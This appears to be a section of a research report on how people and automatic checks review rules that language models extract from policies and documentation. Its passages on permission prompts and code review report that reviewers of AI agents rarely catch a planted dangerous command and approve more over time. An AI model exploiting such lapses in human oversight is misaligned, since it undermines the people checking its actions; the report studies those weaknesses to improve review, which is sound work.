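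Reviewers can also miss errors when all the information they need is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definition of a valid figure, although the definition was at the bottom of every screen. Each percentage is based on very few tables. Still, a reviewer who can spot a changed number may not notice that a refund rule covers the wrong payments.

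Highlighting the doubtful words can save a reviewer time. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts behind a model's answer and found that people checked answers faster with them. It also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. A one-line reason can also direct the reviewer to the problem. In the access-control study by Habib and colleagues, the LLM judge's reasons named both the wrong resource and the right one for 81% of the errors it found. A reviewer can verify "the rule has '$500 or more' where the policy has 'above $500'" in seconds, but a reviewer given only "possible threshold problem" still has to find the discrepancy.

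Explanations may also help reviewers resolve contradictions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports on two small groups, whose members included ethicists and lawyers, that repaired a set of rules with and without a language model's help. They resolved every conflict and redundancy within 25 minutes with the model's help, compared with half without it. The study was preliminary, and practice could account for some of the difference because the same groups worked both ways.

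### Checking a rule through examples

A reviewer can also look at what a rule would do in particular cases. TiCoder, a tool for choosing among pieces of AI-written code, works this way. The user describes a function, and a model writes several versions of it along with some tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output, and the user decides whether that output is right. TiCoder then discards the versions that conflict with the user's answers. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The request leaves open whether a repeated element should appear once or twice, and the user settles this by rejecting a single test.

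In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 programmers three tasks and asked them to pick the correct version of the code from five for each task. Programmers who saw the code without tests were right 40% of the time. Those who first confirmed or rejected two tests were right 84% of the time, and they reported a mental load of 28 out of 100 instead of 45. Part of the gain came from having fewer versions to compare, since correct answers to the tests removed one or two. Programmers who had to supply the tests' outputs themselves were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on having no tests.

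One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it. When the tool hid the answer, half the participants said 3. Judging a proposed outcome is evidently easier than working one out, but Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. On another task, everyone who saw the tool's incorrect outputs rejected them.

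TiCoder gives priority to tests on which the versions disagree. It runs each test on every version and calculates a score:

score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

The two groups are the versions that pass the test and the versions that fail it. If two versions pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and the user's answer will eliminate at least two. If all five pass, the score is 0, because confirming the test would eliminate nothing.

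The same method could work for extracted rules. The shop could have a model extract the refund rule five times, then look for a refund that the five versions treat differently. If three versions say "above $500" and two say "$500 or more", they will differ on a refund of exactly $500. But if all five omit the premium exception, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so some cases have to come from the policy itself.

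AWS's rule-extraction service generates scenarios from the rules it extracts, and the customer gives a thumbs-down to any that look wrong (*Test an Automated Reasoning policy*). If those rules never mention premium contracts, the scenarios may never include a premium customer. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) also recommends examples to help experts spot errors, but warns that a sufficiently varied set is hard to devise.

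People tend to like model-written examples, but their approval is weaker evidence than the share of errors they catch. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), participants assessed scenarios that models had written from food-safety law, and 94% of the 120 completeness ratings were "mostly" or "fully" complete. The physicians who missed most of the errors in drafted patient messages were also satisfied with those drafts.

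### The refund rule on two screens

Suppose the shop's reviewer does not know the policy by heart. A plain screen shows only the rule. A fuller screen adds the policy sentence and the rule's outcome in three cases:

- **Case A:** a standard customer asks for a $700 refund three days after purchase.
- **Case B:** a standard customer asks for a refund of exactly $500.
- **Case C:** a premium customer asks for a $700 refund.

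Under the faithful rule, only case A needs a manager's approval. The table shows what each screen would reveal about the eight faulty rules introduced earlier.

| Failure | Rule alone | Rule with source and three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | Nothing looks wrong. | The policy has no receipt requirement, and case A now has one. |
| Scope too broad | "Any payment" may look odd to someone who thinks of ordinary purchases. | The policy has "refunds". The cases reveal nothing, because all three are refunds. |
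| Shifted threshold | Nothing looks wrong. | Case B needs approval, and the policy has "above $500". |
| Dropped exception | Nothing looks wrong. | Case C needs approval, and the policy exempts premium customers. |
| Contradiction with another rule | Nothing looks wrong. | Case A has two conflicting outcomes, if the screen applies all the shop's rules together. |
| Out of date | Only someone who knows the new limit will notice. | The old policy sentence seems to confirm the rule. |
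| Faithful to an untrue source | Only someone who knows the intended limit will notice. | The policy sentence seems to confirm the rule, but case B may surprise an owner who meant $50. |
| True but useless | The rule may look too obvious to need writing down. | The rule does not settle any of the three cases. |

The fuller screen shows all four errors in which the rule differs from its source, although a reviewer can still miss them. It could make the out-of-date rule and the typing error harder to catch, because seeing a matching source sentence is reassuring. A link to the current policy would help with the out-of-date rule.

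The choice of cases matters as much as their number. None of the three refunds reveals the rule about "any payment", but a case in which a standard customer buys a $600 coat would. The shop could add that case, but a reviewer who has to read ten cases for every rule may stop reading them.

### What the reviewer can do and what stays on record

In memorywire, a proposed entry that needs approval stays invisible to the agent until someone decides on it. The reviewer can approve it, reject it, merge it with an existing entry or delete an older entry that it replaces. Deleting the older entry prevents the common problem of conflicting rules. For example, if the reviewer approved a $1,000 limit but left the $500 limit in place, the agent would have both. However, an entry waits for review only if the request specifies approval or matches a policy that requires it.

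GitLab tells reviewers to correct a rule that misstates the documentation and to restore one that the model dropped. If the extraction tool caused the error, they also report the fault in the tool. If the rule is correct but could be closer to the source, they note this and may leave it alone. GitLab prefers small corrections by hand to another run of the model, because a new run can damage rules that were fine. When the documentation itself is wrong, someone corrects it and runs the extraction again.

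At GitLab, the team that owns the documentation handles approval. In the shop, refund rules would go to whoever wrote the refund policy.

A developer using Boost can reject a rule, reword it or change which files it covers. The agent then uses a tool to write the approved rule to a project file. Laravel keeps these files under version control, so they appear in the same review as the team's code. Colleagues can then catch what the first developer missed, and update a rule when they change the code it describes.

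Reporting an error usually takes more work than accepting it, which can discourage reviewers. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. An organization that worries more about wrong rules than about delays should let reviewers reject a rule without writing a better one.

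A model can rewrite a rule, but someone has to check the result. *RuleChef* (2026) tested this kind of rewriting on rules that find names, dates and other items in text. For each of three faulty rules, the researchers wrote one sentence of feedback, such as an instruction never to treat case numbers like 1432/03 as quantities. A model revised the rules in 92 seconds. The score for quantities, which counts both missed items and false matches, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The other two gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, and one category that had received no feedback fell by 2.7. AWS requires customers to review and accept changes prompted by a thumbs-down, which gives them a chance to catch such side effects.

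The four systems also differ in what they record. memorywire stores the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and any reason given. GitLab requires evidence for a reported error. A reviewer who finds a missing rule cites the passage and the version of the documentation, and a reviewer who finds an unsupported addition cites a contradictory passage or lists the sections searched. Reviewers also log every instance of dropped content in one place so the company can measure how often extraction loses something.

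The guidance does not call for comparable evidence when a reviewer finds nothing wrong, so an approval after twenty minutes of reading can leave the same record as one after two seconds.

### A second reader

A second reader is most useful when the two readers make different mistakes. AgentX tries to achieve this with two models that work in separate contexts. One drafts a research proposal, and the other, called the Auditor, checks it against the underlying code. One draft, which had passed automated validation, proposed combining useful changes from two earlier experiments. The Auditor found that the change supposedly taken from the second experiment was already present in the first, so the combination would have added nothing. An acceptable proposal took two revisions and about 27 minutes. AgentX's drafts were research plans rather than rules, and a few successful cases don't show how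 many errors the Auditor misses.

People who first see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations by theme. Five people read each quotation, some with labels suggested by GPT-4 and some without. Of the labels GPT-4 picked, 40% were chosen by a majority of readers who saw no suggestions, compared with 81 to 87% for readers who saw them, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Telling readers that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

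The share of GPT-4's labels that all five readers chose rose even more, from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the screen highlighted the labels in advance. Highlighting the labels saved no time, but it made readers more confident.

The themes were open to interpretation, so a reader who adopted a suggestion was not necessarily wrong. But when five people approve the same suggestion, their opinions are not independent. If the shop wants a second opinion on the refund rule, the second reviewer could read the policy sentence and write down its conditions before seeing the model's version. This is quick for one sentence but would take a long time for a long manual.

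Automatic findings can anchor people too. At GitLab, human reviewers wait until an AI reviewer has finished and someone has dealt with its findings, so they may assume that little is left to find. Automatic highlights did not anchor the clinicians who looked for omissions in medical summaries.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference.

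### Many similar requests

Most published figures on repeated approval come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Each request covers a single action, not a rule for later work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

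A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a user can reject a sound plan simply to get a different one.

Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the study measured how often people catch a dangerous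 command, which can't be determined from how often they approve prompts.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. Such requests show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A screen that shows only a rule's wording has the same weakness, because the reviewer can't see what will happen to a premium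 customer.

Code review is a closer match to rule review, because reviewers read a lasting change to shared files. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

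The reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out improvement. The median time for a review to arrive also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that anyone read more carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

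An optional feature of memorywire lets the system admit entries without review if they match a pattern the reviewer has consistently approved, though it still logs each one. The reason for those approvals matters, because they could come from a reviewer who read every rule or from one who stopped reading weeks ago. The shop could find out which by planting errors in the queue before it turns the feature on.

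## Automatic checks of a rule against its source

An automatic check tests every rule in a long queue the same way, while a human reviewer may tire. But each kind of check tests for less than a good reviewer would, so a rule can pass one and still be wrong.

### Format and structure

The easiest check to run is format validation, which tests whether a rule has all its required parts and whether each part is the right type. Suppose the shop stores its refund rule in a form with fields for the request, the amount, the exception and the required action. Validation would reject a rule with no action, or one with the word "large" as its amount. It would accept a rule with the wrong amount, or one with an empty exception field, because many rules have no exception.

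In the access-control study by Habib and colleagues, a model fills in a form for each policy sentence, recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. The program that received the forms could not use 32 of 714 (4.5%), usually because a part was missing or of the wrong kind. When the researchers restricted the model's output during generation to text that fits the form, every result was usable. However, the share of answers that exactly matched an annotator's barely changed, from 44.1% to 44.5%.

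Software can also test how a whole set of rules fits together. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier system with five such tests, which check, for example, whether every source sentence has a rule and whether one rule allows what another forbids. They planted 918 structural faults in correct rule sets, and the tests caught 99.7%. They also made 120 rules too broad, as in the earlier example of access to a patient's whole record. The tests caught only 11 of these (9.2%), and they would also miss the problem with the shop's rule about "any payment".

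Tests on the whole set of rules can find contradictions that comparing a rule with one source sentence can't, but they need to recognise when two rules cover the same case. The newer system by Habib and colleagues reports an error if one rule permits and another forbids the same action under the same condition. If the conditions differ, it gives only a warning, because both rules may be legitimate. The shop's two conflicting rules have different conditions, "above $500" and "within 14 days of purchase", so a test like this would produce a warning at most.

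A language model can look for contradictions in ordinary text. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes documentation for code. It splits each draft into single claims, and a smaller model checks each one for contradictions with related documents that the system has already accepted. The system doesn't use low-scoring documents as evidence, so that an early mistake does not become the standard for later drafts. The writing model revises a draft that fails, but if it runs out of attempts, the system saves the best-scoring draft anyway. That may be sensible for documentation, where a gap is also a fault, but a shop would want to hold back a refund rule that kept failing.

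### Text similarity

Another simple check measures how closely a rule's wording resembles its source. If "refund" and "refunds" count as one word, ten of the 16 different words in the faithful refund rule also appear in the policy sentence. Changing "has no premium contract" to "has a premium contract" reverses the rule, so that premium customers need a manager's approval and everyone else is exempt. But the reversed rule scores higher than the faithful one, because it still shares ten words with the policy and has only 15 different words.

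More advanced methods represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and compare the lists. They handle paraphrase better, but they still reduce the comparison to one score, and changing one small word may barely affect that score.

Matching can also reject good rules. Habib and colleagues' system matched an annotator's rules exactly for only 44.5% of sentences, but its output was faithful for 95.7%. They counted output as faithful if it got the main permission or duty right, even with a small fault such as a slightly too general name. Many of the mismatches were differences of convention, such as "appointment_detail" versus "appointment_details".

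On one of the researchers' four collections of sentences, scoring systems by how often they matched the annotator put two of them in the wrong order. A simpler extractor matched the annotator on 74.1% of the 54 sentences, and the researchers' own system matched on 29.6%, but the simpler one was faithful on 79.6% and theirs was faithful on all 54. The researchers judged faithfulness themselves, with a model's help, but without knowing which system had produced each output.

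### An LLM judge and back-translation

An LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, and that "$500 or more" and "above $500" do not. Its accuracy depends partly on how much it has to check at once. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of data and the ten documents it came from, in batches. They had planted 39 errors in the table, some as obvious as swapped columns, and the model found two. Today's models are far more capable, but the request was also hard because it covered many entries and several long documents together.

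Habib and colleagues have a judge compare one rule at a time with its source sentence. People and models can easily misread the rule's structured form, so software first translates it back into English using a fixed template, a step known as back-translation. The judge receives this translation, the source sentence and the two sentences before the source sentence. It may use those two only to work out who "he" or "the user" is. The judge decides whether the source states the rule and whether the rule's resource is the same, broader, narrower or different, and gives a one-line reason. If there is a mismatch, a person accepts or corrects the rule before it takes effect.

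If the shop's system has stored "payment", "above $500" and "manager's approval", the template would produce "A payment above $500 needs a manager's approval". A judge comparing this with the policy should notice that "payment" is broader than the policy's "refund". The fixed template helps because a model writing the sentence might replace "payment" with the more natural "refund" and hide the error. If a rule is already in plain English, as in a context file, a judge can compare it with the source directly.

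The researchers tried the check on the 120 over-broad rules from their earlier work, of which the structural tests had caught 11. It found 109, and it flagged only 2.3% of 610 correct rules. They then planted five more kinds of error:

| Planted error | Cases | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Resource too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 95.0% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |
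| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong automatic response to an event | 50 | 100% |

The 2.3% covers only rules that grant permission. The check also flagged two of 23 correct prohibitions and 15 of 58 correct obligations, which are rules about what a system must do when something happens. Many of the flagged obligations may not have been correct after all. In one, the system sends a message to itself, whereas in the source sentence the message goes to the authors.

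Every error in the table is something a rule wrongly states. The researchers didn't plant any rules that were missing a condition or an exception, so the high catch rates don't show whether the checks would catch a rule that leaves out the premium contract.

### Results on real output

The researchers also ran the check on all 1,148 rules their system had extracted from the 714 sentences. They had found errors in the output for 31 sentences. The check took about three minutes on one local server and sent 75 sentences to a person. Of these, 26 had errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

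A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would find an error in about one of every three, compared with about one in 23 when reading all the output, and would have much less reason to start approving sentences without reading them. The 639 sentences that no one read would still contain five errors.

Three of those five were dropped conditions. The system had dropped a condition in only four sentences, and the check caught one of them, compared with 25 of the 27 other errors. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate. The misses still seem easy to explain, because a rule that has lost its condition stays close to the wording of its source, and the judge's instructions were to decide whether the source stated the rule, not whether the rule included everything in the source.

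Much of the success on real output came from simple tests that use no language model. The system's most common error, in 18 of the 31 sentences, was to record a permission only as a fact about where something belongs. For a sentence in which a doctor is shown a list of appointments, for example, it might record that the list belongs to the system but not that the doctor may view it. The judge can't compare a rule that doesn't exist, so the researchers wrote tests that look for words such as "may", "must" or "is shown" in a sentence that produced no permission or duty. One of these tests flagged 11 sentences, ten of which had errors. Anyone who copied this approach would have to find out which mistakes their own model tends to make.

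A judge may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the rule, and in the main test they were the same model. With a judge from another model family, the check found 24 of the 31 errors instead of 26. When a flag from either judge counted, the check found 27, only one more than the better judge alone. The gain from using a second model was similarly modest in code review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, against 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement at the same budget.

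GitHub's cheapest review tier publishes a finding only if enough of its four reviewers report it. This filters out false alarms but can also discard a bug that only one reviewer found. For refund rules, it would be safer to send a rule to a person if any one judge flags it.

### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues directly tested whether LLM judges detect omissions in notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note until it contained them, then made flawed copies, each with a single change. They removed a fact in 293 copies and added or altered something in 202. The judges assessed each flawed copy and its corrected original separately. The eight judge designs differed in whether the judge was told to look for missing facts, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

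The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the clean note:

result = share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half the share of ties

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

These numbers overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has a clean copy to compare with, so they are not catch rates. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two designs that gave verdicts and looked for missing facts flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

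Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission gives the judge nothing to look up. The judge can search the policy for an invented receipt, but a question such as "Is anything missing?" doesn't direct it to the premium exception. Human reviewers, by contrast, seem to catch omissions about as often as additions.

Rewording the judges' prompts did not solve the problem. One judge that the researchers already used in production had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers then had a program repeatedly rewrite two judges' prompts and keep the best versions, but the improvements disappeared when they tried the prompts on other notes.

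Most of these judges had to answer without reasoning first, which keeps costs down but severely restricts a modern model. When the researchers let one judge reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content rose too, so the gap between the two remained. A judge from a second model family also did far worse on omissions than on additions.

### Listing the source's facts first

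The remedy that worked was to check the note for each important fact separately instead of asking once whether anything was missing. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter. A second step removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether the note contains each remaining fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

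This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that gave a model the same procedure and plenty of room to reason caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much but produced only a score, whereas the longer method identifies the missing fact. Both improved on the ordinary judges, but even the single prompt missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission.

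The list alone explains only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The result was 0.79 when the model had to judge each fact from a similar list separately. One missing fact barely changes an overall score. On average, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so no cut-off separates the two groups well. At the same rate of false alarms, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while using the average caught 7.6%.

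For the shop, a model would read only the policy sentence and list what it contains:

1. The rule covers refunds.
2. It applies to amounts above $500.
3. It requires a manager's approval.
4. It exempts customers with a premium contract.

A model would then check the extracted rule, "If a refund is above $500, get a manager's approval," for each item on the list. It would find the first three items but not the fourth, the premium exemption, so the system would flag the rule and name the exemption as missing. The model that writes the list must not be given the rule first, because it might then list only what the rule contains.

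This could work better for rules than for clinical notes. A good note leaves out many minor details from the conversation, so the check has to ignore some gaps. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing facts of medium importance, they caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. A refund rule has few parts and nearly always needs all of them, so the shop could flag every gap. No one has measured this on extracted rules, though. A model that overlooked the exemption while extracting the rule might also overlook it while writing the list.

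The shop would still need an ordinary judge. A rule that demands a receipt contains all four items on the list, so it would pass. In the experiments, scoring a note by the share of listed facts it contained gave only 0.66 for added and altered content, worse than all eight ordinary designs.

Facts that appeared twice caused a different problem. In 57 of the notes, the researchers removed a fact from its proper place but left a second mention elsewhere. The longer method caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four. The shop could have the same problem if it checked its rule file as a whole, because the model might mark the exemption as present if a rule about delivery times mentioned premium contracts. The shop should therefore compare each refund rule with the list separately.

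The catch rates also changed on real notes from commercial AI scribes. With the same settings, the longer method flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. The audit may have missed faults in some of the notes where it confirmed no error, but a company that adopts such a check still needs to choose its settings by testing them on its own rules, because the published settings may flag far too much.

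### Rechecking evidence before each use

A check at admission can't catch a rule that goes out of date later. GitHub Copilot therefore checks a stored note, which GitHub calls a memory, each time an agent is about to use it.

In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change to a program notices the same version number in three files. It stores a memory with four parts: a subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, citations to the exact line in each file, and the reason this matters. When another agent starts work on the same project, the system adds the most recent memories to that agent's input and instructs it to open the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version.

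GitHub preferred this check to a separate service that would keep cleaning up old memories, because checking a few lines is quick and always uses the agent's current version of the code. Copilot can learn from a proposed change that the team later rejects. The resulting memory stays in storage, but the check should stop Copilot from using it unless the current code supports it.

Copilot creates memories about a project only from the work of people who are allowed to change its code, but every Copilot Memory user with access to the project can benefit from them. Copilot also stores personal preferences, sometimes with a quotation from the user as evidence. It has no code to check these against. According to GitHub's documentation, it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. A user's stored correction therefore gets a weaker check than a fact about the code.

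Memories also expire. At the start of the public preview, GitHub announced a 28-day limit. According to its later documentation, Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and the period may restart whenever an agent successfully checks the memory and uses it. A rule that agents use every week could therefore last indefinitely, as long as it keeps passing the check.

In March, GitHub turned on Copilot Memory by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Organisations still have to enable it. Project owners can read and delete their project's memories, and since May they can turn the feature off for the whole project (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). The prompt that asks permission to store a memory now also shows whether the memory will apply to one user or be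 visible to all the project's contributors.

To test the check, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it published no counts from which to calculate a catch rate. The test was also fairly easy, because a citation to a missing line gives the error away. A harder case would be a memory that cites real lines but draws too broad a conclusion from them. In GitHub's own example, the cited lines show that three version numbers match, but they don't show that the numbers have to match.

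GitHub also ran A/B tests, comparing developers whose agents had memories with developers whose agents didn't. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes into their projects with memories and 83% without. Comments from the code-review agent got positive feedback 77% of the time with memories and 75% without. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. They show that memory as a whole helps, but not how much the check contributes. To measure that, GitHub would need a third group whose agents used the same memories without checking them.

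### Rules that match their source but not the facts

A rule can pass every comparison with its source and still be untrue. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) searched context files from 3,346 open-source projects for dependency rules, which state which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. A language model turned the sentences it found into 184 rules that a program could test, and the program then searched each project's code for violations.

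The program reported that the code already violated 51 of these rules on the day someone wrote them. Human review confirmed 33, or 18% of all the rules. In those 33 cases, the testable rule matched a sentence in the context file that was wrong about the code. The true number is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in five of 40 rules it had passed.

The other 18 reports were false. In 15 of them, extraction had produced a testable rule that didn't fit the sentence or left out a stated exception. Running a rule against real code can therefore also expose a mistake in the rule, although Ghimire and Damian needed people to work out whether the rule or the code was wrong.

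People and models both write context files. About a quarter of the files in the study showed signs of a coding agent when they were first added to the project, but agents don't always leave signs. For 24 of the 33 broken rules, the change that introduced the rule showed no such signs. The 18% therefore measures how often even a model that extracts rules faithfully from such files would copy one that the code doesn't follow, rather than the error rate for extracted rules.

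Simple facts were much more reliable. The same files contained 41,090 references to folders and files, and Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of the wrong references had never been right, so a check when they were written would have caught them. The rest had gone out of date.

The difference seems to be that many dependency rules describe a goal. One file told agents not to use MUI, a library of ready-made screen components, because the team was removing it. The code used MUI in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 places later, so the rule was working as an instruction even though it didn't describe the code accurately. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file.

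A check like Copilot's could do harm here. An agent looking for evidence would find 132 uses of MUI, conclude that the rule was wrong and replace it with a note that the project uses MUI. The note would be accurate, but it would encourage new uses of the library that the team wants to remove. For the shop, a comparison with past refunds could show that managers have been approving everything above $50. That would be a good reason to suspect a typing error in the policy, but managers could equally have been ignoring the policy, and software can't tell which without knowing what the owners decided.

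Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams mark such rules as goals and list the current exceptions. The MUI rule could then read: "Do not use MUI in new code. Existing uses remain until we replace them." An automatic check could apply that rule only to new changes.

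## Judging a rule by the results it produces

Comparing the MUI rule with the code couldn't show whether the rule was worth having. Another way to judge a rule is to have an agent work with and without it, and keep it only if the work improves. GitHub ran A/B tests like this on Copilot's memory as a whole. A team can do the same for one file of rules or a single rule, without anyone having to read the rules first.

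### Running the agent with and without the rule

The shop would start with past refund requests for which it knows the right decision. It would leave out any request that the model saw while writing the rule, because a rule can do well on those by repeating their answers. The rest are *held-out tasks*. The agent handles each one twice under the same conditions, once with the rule and once without. Only the tasks whose outcome changes affect the result:

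gain = (tasks that succeed only with the rule − tasks that succeed only without it) ÷ all tasks

Suppose the shop tests the rule on 138 requests, and the rule turns ten failures into successes and four successes into failures. The net gain is six successes out of 138, or 4.3 percentage points. But agents can act differently on the same request, so even a useless rule would appear to change some outcomes. If each of the 14 changes were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would come up 18% of the time. The shop would need more requests, or several runs of each, before it could trust the result.

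In testing, the agent should also receive the rule the same way it will in real use. *Skills* are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task seems to call for them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) tests agents with no skills, with skills a person picked for the task, and with a library the agent must choose from. The difference between the last two shows how much performance agents lose by failing to find the right instructions. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially once agents had to decide which skills to load from a set that included irrelevant ones.

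A test like this can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a premium customer who wants more than $500 back. About half of random samples of 138 requests would contain no such customer, so a rule without the premium exception could pass. Even if a sample did contain one, a single failure might go unnoticed among ten successes. The shop can deliberately add premium customers to the test only if someone has thought of them.

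The score can also leave out something the shop cares about. If the shop scores its agent by customer feedback, a rule to offer refunds to people who haven't asked for them will look like an improvement.

Finally, a team that keeps rewriting a rule until it passes may succeed by luck. If ten useless rules each independently changed 14 outcomes at random, the best of them would on average appear to gain about six tasks, as much as the rule above. A last test on tasks that played no part in choosing the rule guards against this. *SkillBuffBench* also bars skills that contain a task's output, constants specific to one task, or commands that solve a task directly.

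### Context files for coding agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested context files this way. They built 138 tasks from bug fixes and new features in 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added a context file. They took another 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection based on 11 popular Python projects without such files. An agent succeeded if its change to the code passed all the tests for the task.

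Each agent worked on the 138 tasks under three conditions: with no context file, with a file generated by the command the agent's maker recommends, and with the developers' own file. Only the first two were possible on SWE-bench Lite. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent and model | 138 tasks: no file | 138 tasks: generated file | 138 tasks: developers' file | SWE-bench Lite: no file | SWE-bench Lite: generated file |
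|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 | 48.8 | 48.3 |

Generated files lowered the success rate in five of the eight comparisons. The average drop was about two percentage points on the 138 tasks and half a point on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The abstract has changed since the paper's first version, and its conclusion is now that context files do not generally improve success.

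The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points (7% in relative terms). If the two kinds of file were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time. Since this was one of four such comparisons, the result is fairly weak evidence that developers write better files.

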